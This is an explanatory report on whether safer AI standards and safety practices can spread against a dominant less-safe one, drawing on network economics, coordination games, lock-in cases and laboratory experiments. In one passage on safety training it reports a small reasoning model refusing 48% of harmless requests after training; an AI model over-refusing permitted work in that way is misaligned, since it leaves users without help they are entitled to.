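# Whether a safer AI standard can win adoption against a dominant but less safe one

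## What is being adopted, and what makes safety different from other qualities?

People choose many products and practices partly because other people have chosen them. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and companies that exchange documents do best with a shared file format, even if a few would have preferred another. A standard here means any system, technical protocol or safety practice whose value to one adopter depends on how many others adopt it. The dominant standard is the one most adopters use now.

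Artificial intelligence has standards of this kind, and some are safer than others, meaning that they are less likely to cause accidents or harder to misuse. The safer ones may not spread even if most people would rather live in a world that used them, because each adopter weighs its own gains and losses given what everyone else is doing. An adopter that switches alone may bear the whole burden of switching and get little of the benefit. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes this problem for AI companies. Each may prefer to compete with safe systems but believe that it can't, because a rival would reach the market first.

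### Assistants, protocols and practices

Users and businesses choose a model or an assistant. For example, a travel agency picks one company's model over another's for the chatbot on its website.

Software makers choose a technical protocol, which is an agreed format for exchanging information between programs. Suppose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight) could show a website a signed record of what their owners had authorised them to buy. That would prevent some fraud, but there is no benefit in giving an agent this record if websites cannot read it.

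Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, choose which safety practices to adopt. One such practice is letting outsiders test a model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

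Other people's choices matter in each case, but for different reasons. The signed record works only between programs that both support it. A tested model runs just as well if no other developer tests anything, but a month's delay for testing puts its developer at a greater disadvantage when rivals do not delay.

### How adopters affect one another

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) divides these effects into direct and indirect. Telephones have a direct network effect because each new subscriber is another person to call. Indirect effects work through a related market. When more people own a type of computer, programmers write more software for it, which benefits every owner. An AI assistant can give a good answer even if it has only one user, so most of its network effect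 would be indirect, coming from the tools and services that other companies build around it.

The installed base is the users and equipment already committed to a standard. Klemperer observes that a large installed base helps a seller by offering new customers more network benefits now and by leading buyers to expect strong sales later. A switching cost is the money or effort an adopter spends once to move from one standard to another. It arises whenever a customer has made an investment that works only with the current seller, such as learning a program's commands, and would have to repeat it with a new one.

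Interoperability is the ability of products built on different standards to work together. It weakens the advantage of a large installed base, because people who buy the less popular product can still reach everyone who uses the more popular one. Klemperer notes that large firms may therefore prefer their products to be incompatible with their rivals' products.

Network effects favour whichever product adopters expect others to choose, whether it is better or worse. Klemperer points out that those expectations can settle on a low-quality product simply because its maker succeeded in the past. A safer standard can lose in this way, as can a faster or cheaper one.

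### What sets safety apart

Much of the benefit of a safer AI assistant goes to people who had no part in choosing it, whereas a faster one benefits the person who pays for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Economists call a harm to people outside the transaction a negative externality. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms, because a company's own losses do not match the harm to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an AI example. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer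 does not pay for.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) expresses the gap as a formula for a company deciding how widely to deploy AI agents. If a security breach has probability *p* and would cost the company *L*, the company's expected loss is *p* × *L*. The expected loss to society is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the damage to customers, partners and infrastructure as a multiple of the company's own loss. If *e* is 2, the company counts only a third of the harm. It may then deploy agents more widely than is best for society, even though it has calculated its own interest correctly.

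Safety is also hard to observe. A buyer knows the price of an assistant before paying and can judge its speed within minutes, but a dangerous failure may come once in a million uses. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly, and add that even the developers of a neural network may struggle to predict its failures. Customers could learn from accidents which product is safer, but only after they and the public have suffered them. A buyer who cannot tell which product is safer has little reason to pay more for it.

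The safety cost is the money, time or capability that an adopter gives up by choosing the safer standard. Testing takes staff and money. It also delays release, which hurts a company if the first to release a product keeps the customers. A safety limit can reduce performance, as a speed cap does on a self-driving car, and a company that declines to build a risky product gives up the revenue. Askell and colleagues describe all these sacrifices, but add that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, in which case a delay does much less damage.

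The loss of capability is the part researchers have measured most directly, and their results range from severe to barely detectable. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, to refuse harmful requests. Training on one existing set of examples raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% but lowered its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. The researchers suspected that the examples were too unlike the model's own writing, so they had the model rephrase them and trained it on the rephrased versions instead. This gave an accuracy of 48.7% and a safety score of 96.3%.

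*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) reports still better results with a different method and a different model of similar size. At each training step, the method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would directly worsen the model's reasoning. The average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the general ability score fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. On a model twice as large, general ability rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8.

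In tests of mistaken refusals, however, the smaller model refused 48% of harmless requests after the training, up from 5% before. Further training on harmless requests reduced this to 22% but lowered safety by a few points. These refusals make the model less useful to customers, but mathematics and coding tests do not measure them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating AI systems, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other. The two experiments support this, since the loss of usefulness depended heavily on the method and part of it appeared outside the usual tests.

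Sometimes safety pays the buyer outright. People would not pay much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI remarks, and a business has similar reasons to want an agent that does not delete its files. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the travel agencies mentioned above. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has its own reasons to want a safer one. In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is

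*a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* is the extra cost that comes from imperfect training, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data and *β* is how quickly more data reduces accidents. More safety training lowers the agency's costs and helps it against its competitors. Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. The company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value it creates.

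This is encouraging, but only for a limited class of harms. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that an agency suffers from its own accidents through lost reputation or penalties. That last assumption fails when the harm is to the victim of a faked intimate image.

### When confidence is enough

Whether a safer standard can spread depends on how these gains and costs combine. Two tables show the main possibilities for two developers, A and B, who each decide whether to have outsiders test their models before release. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

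**Assurance game**

| | B is safer | B is less safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safer** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is less safe** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both test, customers trust the products and each developer gets 4. If neither does, each gets 2. A developer that tests alone loses time and customers and gets 0. Its rival picks up those customers but gets only 3, because its untested product could fail and scare buyers away from both companies.

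A does better by testing if B tests (4 rather than 3) and by not testing if B doesn't (2 rather than 0). Both outcomes, where both test or neither does, are stable because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone, but both developers prefer the one where both test. A will choose to test without any reward or punishment if it is confident enough that B will too, which with these numbers means a chance above two in three.

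**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is safer | B is less safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safer** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A is less safe** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only one payoff has changed here. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests now gets 5, perhaps because the customers it wins will stay for years. If B tests, A does better by skipping, 5 against 4. If B skips, A still does better by skipping, 2 against 0. B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both tested. Being confident that the rival will test doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can still gain by skipping.

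The second game therefore needs different payoffs. Suppose that a regulator fines any developer that skips testing. A fine of between 1 and 2 lowers the payoff for skipping while the rival tests from 5 to below 4, but skipping is still the better reply to a rival that skips. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a developer does better by testing only if it is confident enough that its rival will test. With a fine above 2, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

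Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, takes a prisoner's dilemma in which there is always a six-in-ten chance of another round. Players either defect every time or play "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each expect a total payoff of 7.5, while a player who always defects against one of them expects 7. The series is an assurance game, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

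Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, introduced the "assurance problem" alongside the "isolation paradox". Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that the isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In Sen's assurance problem, cooperating is the best choice only when all the others cooperate. This is a stricter condition than most standards face, since many need only a critical mass of adopters. The assurance game is also known as the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Skyrms uses the example of two men sitting side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each wants to row if the other does. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each man has a pair of oars and both are so tired that neither wants to row whatever the other does.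 They then stay where they are, though both would rather be across the lake.

Askell and colleagues conclude that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. It is therefore useful to know which game one is in.

Technical protocols usually resemble the first table. In OpenAI's example, a manufacturer of USB connectors gains little by departing from the USB standard because its plugs would not fit most devices. Safety practices are harder to classify. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that the same decision can fit either table. Two parties each choose whether to start a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one itself. Starting the process brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts it and expected damage of *r*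 to both.

Suppose first that two such processes do twice the damage of one, and that *r* is 3/4. A party that starts alone gets 1/4. If both start, each gets −1/2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Starting is the better choice whatever the other party does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same is true for any *r* between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is above 1, the dilemma disappears because starting hurts the party that starts more than it helps.

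Suppose instead that a single process does all the damage and a second adds none, and let *r* be 3/2. If the other party holds back, holding back gives 0 and starting gives −1/2. If the other party starts, holding back gives −3/2 and starting gives −1/2, because the damage will happen anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. Each party therefore does best by doing what the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Two people who agree that a technology is very dangerous can still disagree about whether mutual confidence would be enough to stop it, because they disagree about whether a second reckless developer makes matters worse. Conitzer finds the bad outcome of this game, where both start, so odd that the best explanation on offer is that everyone got into the habit of pressing ahead while the risks were small and still expects everyone else to do so.

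All of these tables give payoffs only for the parties making the choice, who are assumed to do better when both are safe. That assumption may be false when the harm falls mostly on outsiders. If two developers get 3 each when both skip the tests and 2 each when both run them, they have no problem to solve between themselves, however bad the result is for everyone else. Askell and colleagues therefore treat poor safety as a collective action problem for companies only when the companies would also prefer to be safer. When they would not, promises between them achieve nothing, and the pressure has to come from customers or the law.

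## Why would people stay with a standard they would all rather leave?

Companies that would all prefer a safer standard can still fail to adopt it, and it is not obvious why. The bad outcome is stable in an assurance game, but real companies do not have to choose only once, at the same time, and without seeing each other's choices. One can switch first and let the others see it.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard could trap an industry in an inferior one. They concluded that this can happen if each firm is unsure what the others want, but not if firms have the same preferences and all know it.

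### Firms that know one another's preferences

Suppose ten firms use an old standard, and each gets one chance, in turn and in public, to switch to a new one. Either standard is worth more to a firm when more of the others use it. Every firm would rather have all ten on the new standard than all ten on the old. All the firms know this.

If ten firms decide in turn, and each most wants all ten to be on the new standard, they will all switch without a subsidy or a law. Once the first nine have switched, the tenth will too, because otherwise it would be alone on the old standard. The ninth can predict this, so if the first eight have switched, it will switch as well, knowing that the tenth will follow. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first, which switches because it expects the other nine to follow.

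For this argument to hold, the first firm must trust that the second trusts the third, and so on down the line. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) accept that moving in turn removes the starkest traps, but only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". If the first firm suspects that one of the other nine is confused or short of cash, it may reasonably hesitate.

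The result also depends on the firms wanting the same thing. In an example with two firms, A would like both to switch and B would like both to stay:

| | Alone on old | Alone on new | Both on old | Both on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Firm B** | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

If A moves first, it switches. B then gets −2 if it stays alone and −1 if it follows, so it follows. If B moves first, it stays. A then gets 0 if it stays and −1 if it switches alone, so it stays too. Whoever moves first therefore gets the outcome it prefers. But B's refusal works only because it is final. If B could reconsider after seeing A switch, A would switch and B would follow.

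The two payoffs add up to 0 in either case, so neither outcome is better overall. Small changes to the numbers produce mistakes in both directions. If A's payoff from a joint switch were 2 instead of 1, B would still stay when it moves first, and the firms would miss a total gain of 1. This is excess inertia, a failure to move to a new standard when the total gains from moving exceed the total costs. If A's payoff stayed at 1 but B's payoff from a joint switch fell to −1.5, A would still switch when it moves first, B would still follow, and the firms would end up with a total of −0.5. This is excess momentum, a move to a new standard when the total costs exceed the total gains.

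### Firms that have to guess

A firm rarely knows how badly its rivals want a change. Farrell and Saloner showed that this ignorance can produce excess inertia, where firms stay with a standard even though they would all rather switch. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) turns Farrell and Saloner's model into a game with simple numbers, which makes the reasoning easy to follow.

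Each of two players privately draws a number *k* between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A higher *k* means the player is keener on the new standard. If both stay on the old standard, each gets 7. A player who stays while the other switches gets 5. A player who switches alone gets *k*, and if both switch, each gets their own *k* + 2. In the first of two rounds, each player either switches irreversibly or waits. In the second, a player who waited sees what the other did and chooses whether to switch.

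A player with *k* above 5 would like both to switch, because *k* + 2 is more than 7. A player with *k* below 3 will never switch, because staying is better even if the other player leaves. Any player with *k* above 3 will switch if the other does so first.

A player whose *k* is exactly 6 does equally well on average by switching at once or by waiting. If she switches at once, there is a 70% chance that the other player's *k* is at least 3, in which case both end up on the new standard and she gets 8. Otherwise she is alone on it and gets 6, so her average is 7.4. If she waits, there is a 40% chance that the other player's *k* is above 6, in which case he switches first and she follows and gets 8. Otherwise both stay on the old standard and she gets 7, so her average is again 7.4. Players whose *k* is above 6 therefore switch first, those between 3 and 6 wait and follow if the other player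 switches, and those below 3 stay on the old standard.

Now suppose both players draw 5.5. Each would get 7.5 from a joint switch and gets 7 from staying, but neither is keen enough to risk going first, so they stay. This happens whenever both numbers fall between 5 and 6, which is one pair in a hundred. It happens more often when switching alone is less rewarding. If a player who switches alone gets only half of *k*, nobody with a number below 7.3 goes first, and about five pairs in a hundred stay although both players would rather switch.

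Pairs who disagree can fail to switch when they should, or switch when they should stay. Switching together raises the players' combined payoff whenever their two numbers add up to more than 10. Players with 5.9 and 4.9 should therefore switch, but neither leads. Players with 6.1 and 3.1 should stay, but the player with 6.1 leads, the other follows to avoid being left alone, and their combined payoff falls from 14 to 13.2.

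### What talking can and cannot do

An obvious remedy is to let the players talk. Before the first round, each says which standard they prefer, without being bound by it. Two players with 5.5 both say "new" and switch immediately, which solves the problem. They have no reason to lie, because each gains from letting the other know their preference.

Talk has the opposite effect when preferences differ. A player who hears "old" learns that the other's *k* is below 5. The chance that the other would follow drops from 70% to 40%, so a player needs a *k* of 6.2 instead of 6 for leading to be worthwhile. If one player has a *k* of 6.1 and the other 4.5, then without talk the first switches and the second follows, which raises their combined payoff from 14 to 14.6. If they talk, the second says it prefers the old standard, the first decides not to risk switching, and both stay. The change in the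 threshold is small, but the mechanism is general. A reluctant firm that would have followed a leader can deter the leader by admitting its reluctance.

Safety often resembles this second case. If a new standard is simply faster, most firms gain from it and will say so. Much of the benefit of a safer standard goes to outsiders, so firms differ in how much they gain from it. A bank whose AI agent moves its clients' money has good reason to want one, while a company whose image generator harms people who are not its customers has much less. If asked whether they wanted a stricter standard, the two firms would truthfully give different answers.

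### The cost of going early

In these games everyone can change over within two rounds. An installed base usually takes years to replace, because people bought their equipment at different times and keep it until it wears out. Farrell and Saloner studied this gradual change in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). The first adopters bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, because hardly anyone else uses the new standard at first. The benefits come later and go equally to people who waited.

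The first makers of AI agents to support a signed record of purchase permissions, for instance, would pay for the work while almost no website could read the record. Their support would encourage websites to adopt it, and other agent makers would then join a system that already worked. Each maker would therefore prefer to let others go first. This is excess inertia again, and it can occur even when everyone knows what the others want.

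Gradual change can also produce excess momentum, because people who choose the new standard have no reason to count the loss to users of the old one. Those users have fewer and fewer others to share it with. This could help a safer standard once it has begun to spread. But the safer standard may equally be the old one, in which case a new and less safe rival could draw away newcomers and leave the cautious users with a product that nobody supports.

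Sellers can exploit both effects. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. They also found that announcing a product before it is ready can decide whether it succeeds, because some buyers who would otherwise have adopted the old standard will wait for it. Neither tactic is always bad for society, since price cuts, for example, can block a worse standard as well as a better one.

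### How a standard gets ahead in the first place

All of this assumes that one standard already dominates. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied how one technology comes to dominate. He analysed a market in which people choose between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them.

In an invented example, half of all adopters naturally prefer standard A, which is worth 10 more to them than B, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each earlier adopter of a standard adds 1 to its value for the next person. People arrive in random order. At first they all choose their own favourite, so A's lead over B goes up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. But if A ever leads by more than 10, the people who naturally prefer B start choosing A too, and everybody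 chooses A from then on. If a few more of B's natural supporters had happened to arrive early, everybody would have ended up with B.

Arthur concluded that a market can lock in to a less efficient technology, and that nobody could have predicted the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect a technology to win have another reason to choose it.

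He also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse the outcome, and the example shows why. If A leads by 100, a subsidy for B must exceed 90 to win over even people who naturally prefer B, and 110 to win over the rest. Both figures rise with every new adopter of A. Helping a safer standard therefore costs least before there is a leader, when people also know least about which standard is safer.

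### Keyboards and reactors

Economists have argued for decades about whether people have ever stayed with a standard they would all rather leave. The most famous candidate is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines without typebars didn't have this problem, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Even so, the industry was moving rapidly to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

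David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was designed for Remington's QWERTY machines. Because a typist's skill worked on only one layout, each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy one. Meanwhile, it was becoming cheap for manufacturers to change a machine's layout but expensive to retrain a person, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David believed the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

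In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout and judged it about as good as the alternatives. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) went further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to users' needs and the technical problems of the time.

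Farrell and Klemperer distinguish whether QWERTY passed a fair market test in the 1890s from whether switching would be worth the cost today, two questions that this dispute tends to confuse. David's history of how machines and typists came to depend on each other could be correct even if QWERTY is a good layout. His case that QWERTY was a costly mistake is weaker, and the Navy figure counts against it, because an employer who could recover the cost of retraining in ten days would not need to wait for other employers to switch. David replies that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that a typist can take to another job. But few typists leave within two weeks, so if the gain had been that large, some employer would probably have retrained its typists.

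*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) presents a case with higher stakes. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water, although some engineers considered other designs better. Cowan attributed this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Light water had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready. The advantage came mostly from experience in building one design, so this case is closer to Arthur's model than to a telephone network. It also shows that the decisive early event need not be random, since the Navy chose light water for good reasons that were specific to submarines.

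Cowan's case has the same weakness as David's. The rival designs never received comparable development, so nobody can know how well they would have performed with it. Clear examples are scarce. Hossain and Morgan (2009) noted in *The Quest for QWERTY* that textbooks still relied on the keyboard and on the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats some thirty years earlier.

### Markets in the laboratory

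Hossain and Morgan therefore built markets in which one standard was indisputably worse. Eighty people played in groups of four, with two players of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. In each round, everyone chose one of two platforms. Players earned more on a platform with more players of the opposite type and fewer of their own.

In one version, each player earned 9 after fees if all four chose platform A and 7 if all four chose platform B. A player who switched alone to the other platform earned 1, so both outcomes were stable, as in an assurance game. Each market lasted 15 rounds, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five.

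None of the 60 markets stayed stuck on the worse platform. HKUST (2010), the university where Hossain worked, reports that a better platform with a higher fee gained users more slowly but still reached 90% of the market after four rounds. When the worse platform was the newcomer, it attracted some players for two rounds and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also suggested that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

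That conclusion was premature. The players knew the payoffs and could change platform in every round, with nothing to relearn or replace, so one would expect them to leave a worse platform. Bozzo (2009) objected on a blog that the payoffs also left out learning by use and the growth of complementary products, and that it would be easy to design payoffs like Arthur's that did produce lock-in. The experiment is good evidence that a head start alone doesn't protect a bad standard, but much weaker evidence about standards that are hard to leave.

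Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, showed that even the original result was fragile. They first replicated it with Norwegian students, using Hossain and Morgan's own software. They then changed only one payoff, the one a player received for being on the worse platform B with both players of the opposite type while the other player of the same type was on A. They raised it from 13 before the fee, as in the version above, to 24.

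After the change, the better platform's market share stayed below 30% over the last ten rounds, whereas with the original payoffs it had stayed above 80% from the eighth round on. Standard theory implies that the change should make no difference. A player in that position was already right to be on B, so the bonus alters nobody's best choice. The position also cannot last, because the player left alone on A earns only 1 and would do better to come back. A similar change to a second set of payoffs also destroyed coordination.

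Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people repeat choices that have recently paid well. Occasionally someone on the worse platform won the large prize and then chose that platform again. Heggedal and Helland compare the prize to the high profits of a seller with no competitor on a platform. A company tempted by the chance to be the only supplier left on an older, less safe standard would be in a similar position.

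The players never settled on either platform, so they did not get stuck on the worse one. By the last set of rounds under the changed payoffs, 27% of choices differed from the same player's previous choice, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say that these were not QWERTY outcomes. They found some sign of a head-start effect, though. When the worse platform had come first, players were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the changed payoffs. The estimate under the original payoffs was 9 points, but less certain.

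Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes further experiments by Hossain, Morgan and Dylan Minor. Nearly all the markets tipped to one platform, including some in which the two platforms were identical. Both platforms survived only when each suited a different type of player and that fit mattered substantially more than the difference in quality. A safer standard might survive in the same way, by serving hospitals or banks that need it while everyone else uses another.

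None of these experiments included the uncertainty about other people's wishes that is central to the 1985 model. Heggedal and colleagues tested it by having students play the game with the private number *k*. Over 1,913 games, the followers behaved almost exactly as Farrell and Saloner's model predicts. Among followers with middling numbers, about nine in ten switched if the other player had switched, and more than nine in ten stayed if the other player had waited.

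Players were less willing to lead than the model predicts. Among those with *k* above 7, 92% switched at once when switching alone paid the full *k*, which for them was better than having both players stay. When switching alone paid only half of *k*, so that leading made sense only if the other player was likely to follow, 71% of players in the same range switched at once. Fear of ending up alone held the others back, although those who did lead usually found a follower.

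Pairs who preferred the same standard earned 95% of the maximum possible payoff when they could exchange messages first, compared with 89% when they could not. The theory predicted that messages would harm pairs who disagreed, but this harm did not clearly appear. Some players just below the threshold were too eager to lead rather than too cautious. But only 20 students played the version with messages, in a single session, so this part of the theory remains largely untested.

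Heggedal and colleagues also calculated what subsidies would achieve in the game. The effect was the same whether the money rewarded a successful joint switch or compensated a player who had switched alone. Each unit spent raised the players' payoffs by less than one unit, and the return fell as the subsidy grew. By that measure a subsidy is a poor investment, but the calculation counts only the two players. A subsidy for a safer standard could still be worth paying if the switch prevented enough harm to other people.

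## How many early adopters does a safer standard need?

A sponsor of a safer standard does not have to pay everyone to adopt it, because once enough people have adopted it, the others will follow to stay compatible with them. Critical mass is the share of adopters beyond which a standard spreads without further support. Tipping is the rapid movement of a whole market or group to one standard once critical mass is passed. A small model shows what critical mass depends on and why interoperability can raise or lower it.

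### A formula for critical mass

Suppose everyone uses either the dominant standard or a safer one, and a share *x* of them use the safer one. Each user gets a benefit *n* from being able to work with every other user. Someone on the other standard is worth *c* times as much to a user as someone on the same standard, where *c* is the degree of interoperability, from 0 to 1.

A user of the safer standard then gets a network benefit of *n*[*x* + *c*(1 − *x*)], and a user of the dominant one gets *n*[(1 − *x*) + *cx*]. The difference is *n*(1 − *c*)(2*x* − 1), which is negative when the safer standard has less than half the users.

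Two more quantities matter. The adopter's own net gain from the safer standard, apart from network effects, is *q*. It includes, for example, the accidents the adopter avoids, minus the safety cost. The switching cost is *k*. A user of the dominant standard will switch when

*q* − *k* + *n*(1 − *c*)(2*x* − 1) > 0

so the critical mass is

*x\** = 1/2 + (*k* − *q*) / (2*n*(1 − *c*))

With *n* = 10 and *k* = 2, it takes these values:

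| | No interoperability (*c* = 0) | Partial interoperability (*c* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Large own gain (*q* = 4)** | 40% | 25% |
| **Small own gain (*q* = 1)** | 55% | 62.5% |

In the top row, each user would be better off by 2 if everyone switched. But the first user to switch alone would gain that 2 and lose 10 in network benefits, so nobody switches. This is the excess inertia described in the previous section. Once 40% of users have switched, the network disadvantage falls to 2 and cancels the gain. Interoperability reduces the network benefits at stake from 10 to 4, so the gain outweighs the disadvantage once more than 25% have switched.

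In the bottom row, the safer standard's own benefits are smaller than the cost of switching, so people will switch only to join a majority. Interoperability makes joining the majority less important, which raises the critical mass from 55% to 62.5%. Interoperability helps the safer standard only if the standard's own benefits exceed the cost of switching. Enough interoperability removes the tipping point altogether. When *c* is above 0.8, a user with *q* = 4 will switch without waiting for anybody, and when it is above 0.9, a user with *q* = 1 will stay with the dominant standard even if everyone else has left.

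New users are a partial exception because they have nothing to switch from, so their *k* is 0. A newcomer with *q* = 1 chooses the safer standard once its share passes 45%, or 37.5% with partial interoperability. The same degree of interoperability can therefore help the safer standard attract newcomers while making existing users less likely to switch.

Switching costs also protect early progress. With *q* = 4 and no interoperability, people who have adopted the safer standard go back only if its share falls below 20%. Between 20% and 40%, existing users of either standard do not switch. So if a sponsor runs out of money at 35%, the safer standard keeps the users it has, and its share will creep up as newcomers arrive, because they prefer it when its share is above 30%.

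The formula does not include harm to outsiders. A standard with *q* = 1 would still have a critical mass of 55% even if it prevented a great deal of harm to the public.

### When users differ

The formula assumes that users are identical and look only at the standard's present share of the whole market. Both assumptions matter.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the model works equally well for 100 companies considering a safer standard. Suppose one company has a threshold of 0 and adopts regardless of the others. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first adoption triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and so on until all 100 have adopted.

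If a company whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1, the company whose threshold is 0 still adopts, but no company is willing to be second, and the process ends with one adopter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. An observer who saw one adopter in a hundred would probably conclude, wrongly, that the other companies did not want the standard.

One company's decision may matter less when many companies could adopt the standard and some of them act unpredictably. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups of 100 people, each of whom joined once a certain number of others had. These thresholds varied around an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. When people departed from their thresholds about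 3% of the time, every group reached full participation, because someone always happened to join early enough to keep it growing. Groups of 1,000 got there even faster, but groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

Group size therefore matters a great deal for AI. Among millions of users, a few will try a safer product for reasons of their own, so the absence of one enthusiast makes little difference. But one company's refusal could decide the result when there are only a handful of frontier developers. The simulation is somewhat optimistic even for a large market, since a business does not replace its main AI system on a whim.

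Differences between users can also stop adoption halfway. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) warns that models with identical users make tipping look easier than it is. Suppose that in the formula *n* = 10, *k* = 2 and there is no interoperability, but half of the users have *q* = 8 and the other half have *q* = 0. The average *q* is still 4, but the critical mass is now 20% for the keen half and 60% for the reluctant half. If the first 20% or so of adopters are all keen users, the rest of the keen half follows, but adoption of the safer standard stops at 50% because the reluctant half needs 60%.

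A sponsor might do better to recruit some reluctant users. Suppose it persuades 22% of all users, drawn equally from the keen and reluctant halves. The remaining keen users then follow, which raises the share to 61%, enough for everyone else to adopt too. Recruiting reluctant users costs more per person, but the remaining keen users adopt without being recruited once enough others have.

### What people expect of each other

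People who will live with a choice for years care more about a standard's future share than its present one, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If all users with *q* = 4 believe that everyone is about to switch, they will switch at once, even from a share of zero, but if they believe that nobody will, they will stay.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance as a principle for predicting which outcome people will reach in a game. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, an option is risk dominant if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either. The market model has a close equivalent. For a user who expects an even split, the network term is zero, so the safer standard is the better choice whenever *q* is greater than *k*. Adopters would also gain from switching together under exactly that condition.

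A safety practice can be better for everyone and still be the worse choice for a developer unsure what its rival will do, if going first is much more dangerous than holding out. In the assurance game at the start of this report, both developers do best if both test, but each should test only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. If the rival is equally likely to test or skip, a developer does better by skipping, which makes skipping the risk-dominant choice.

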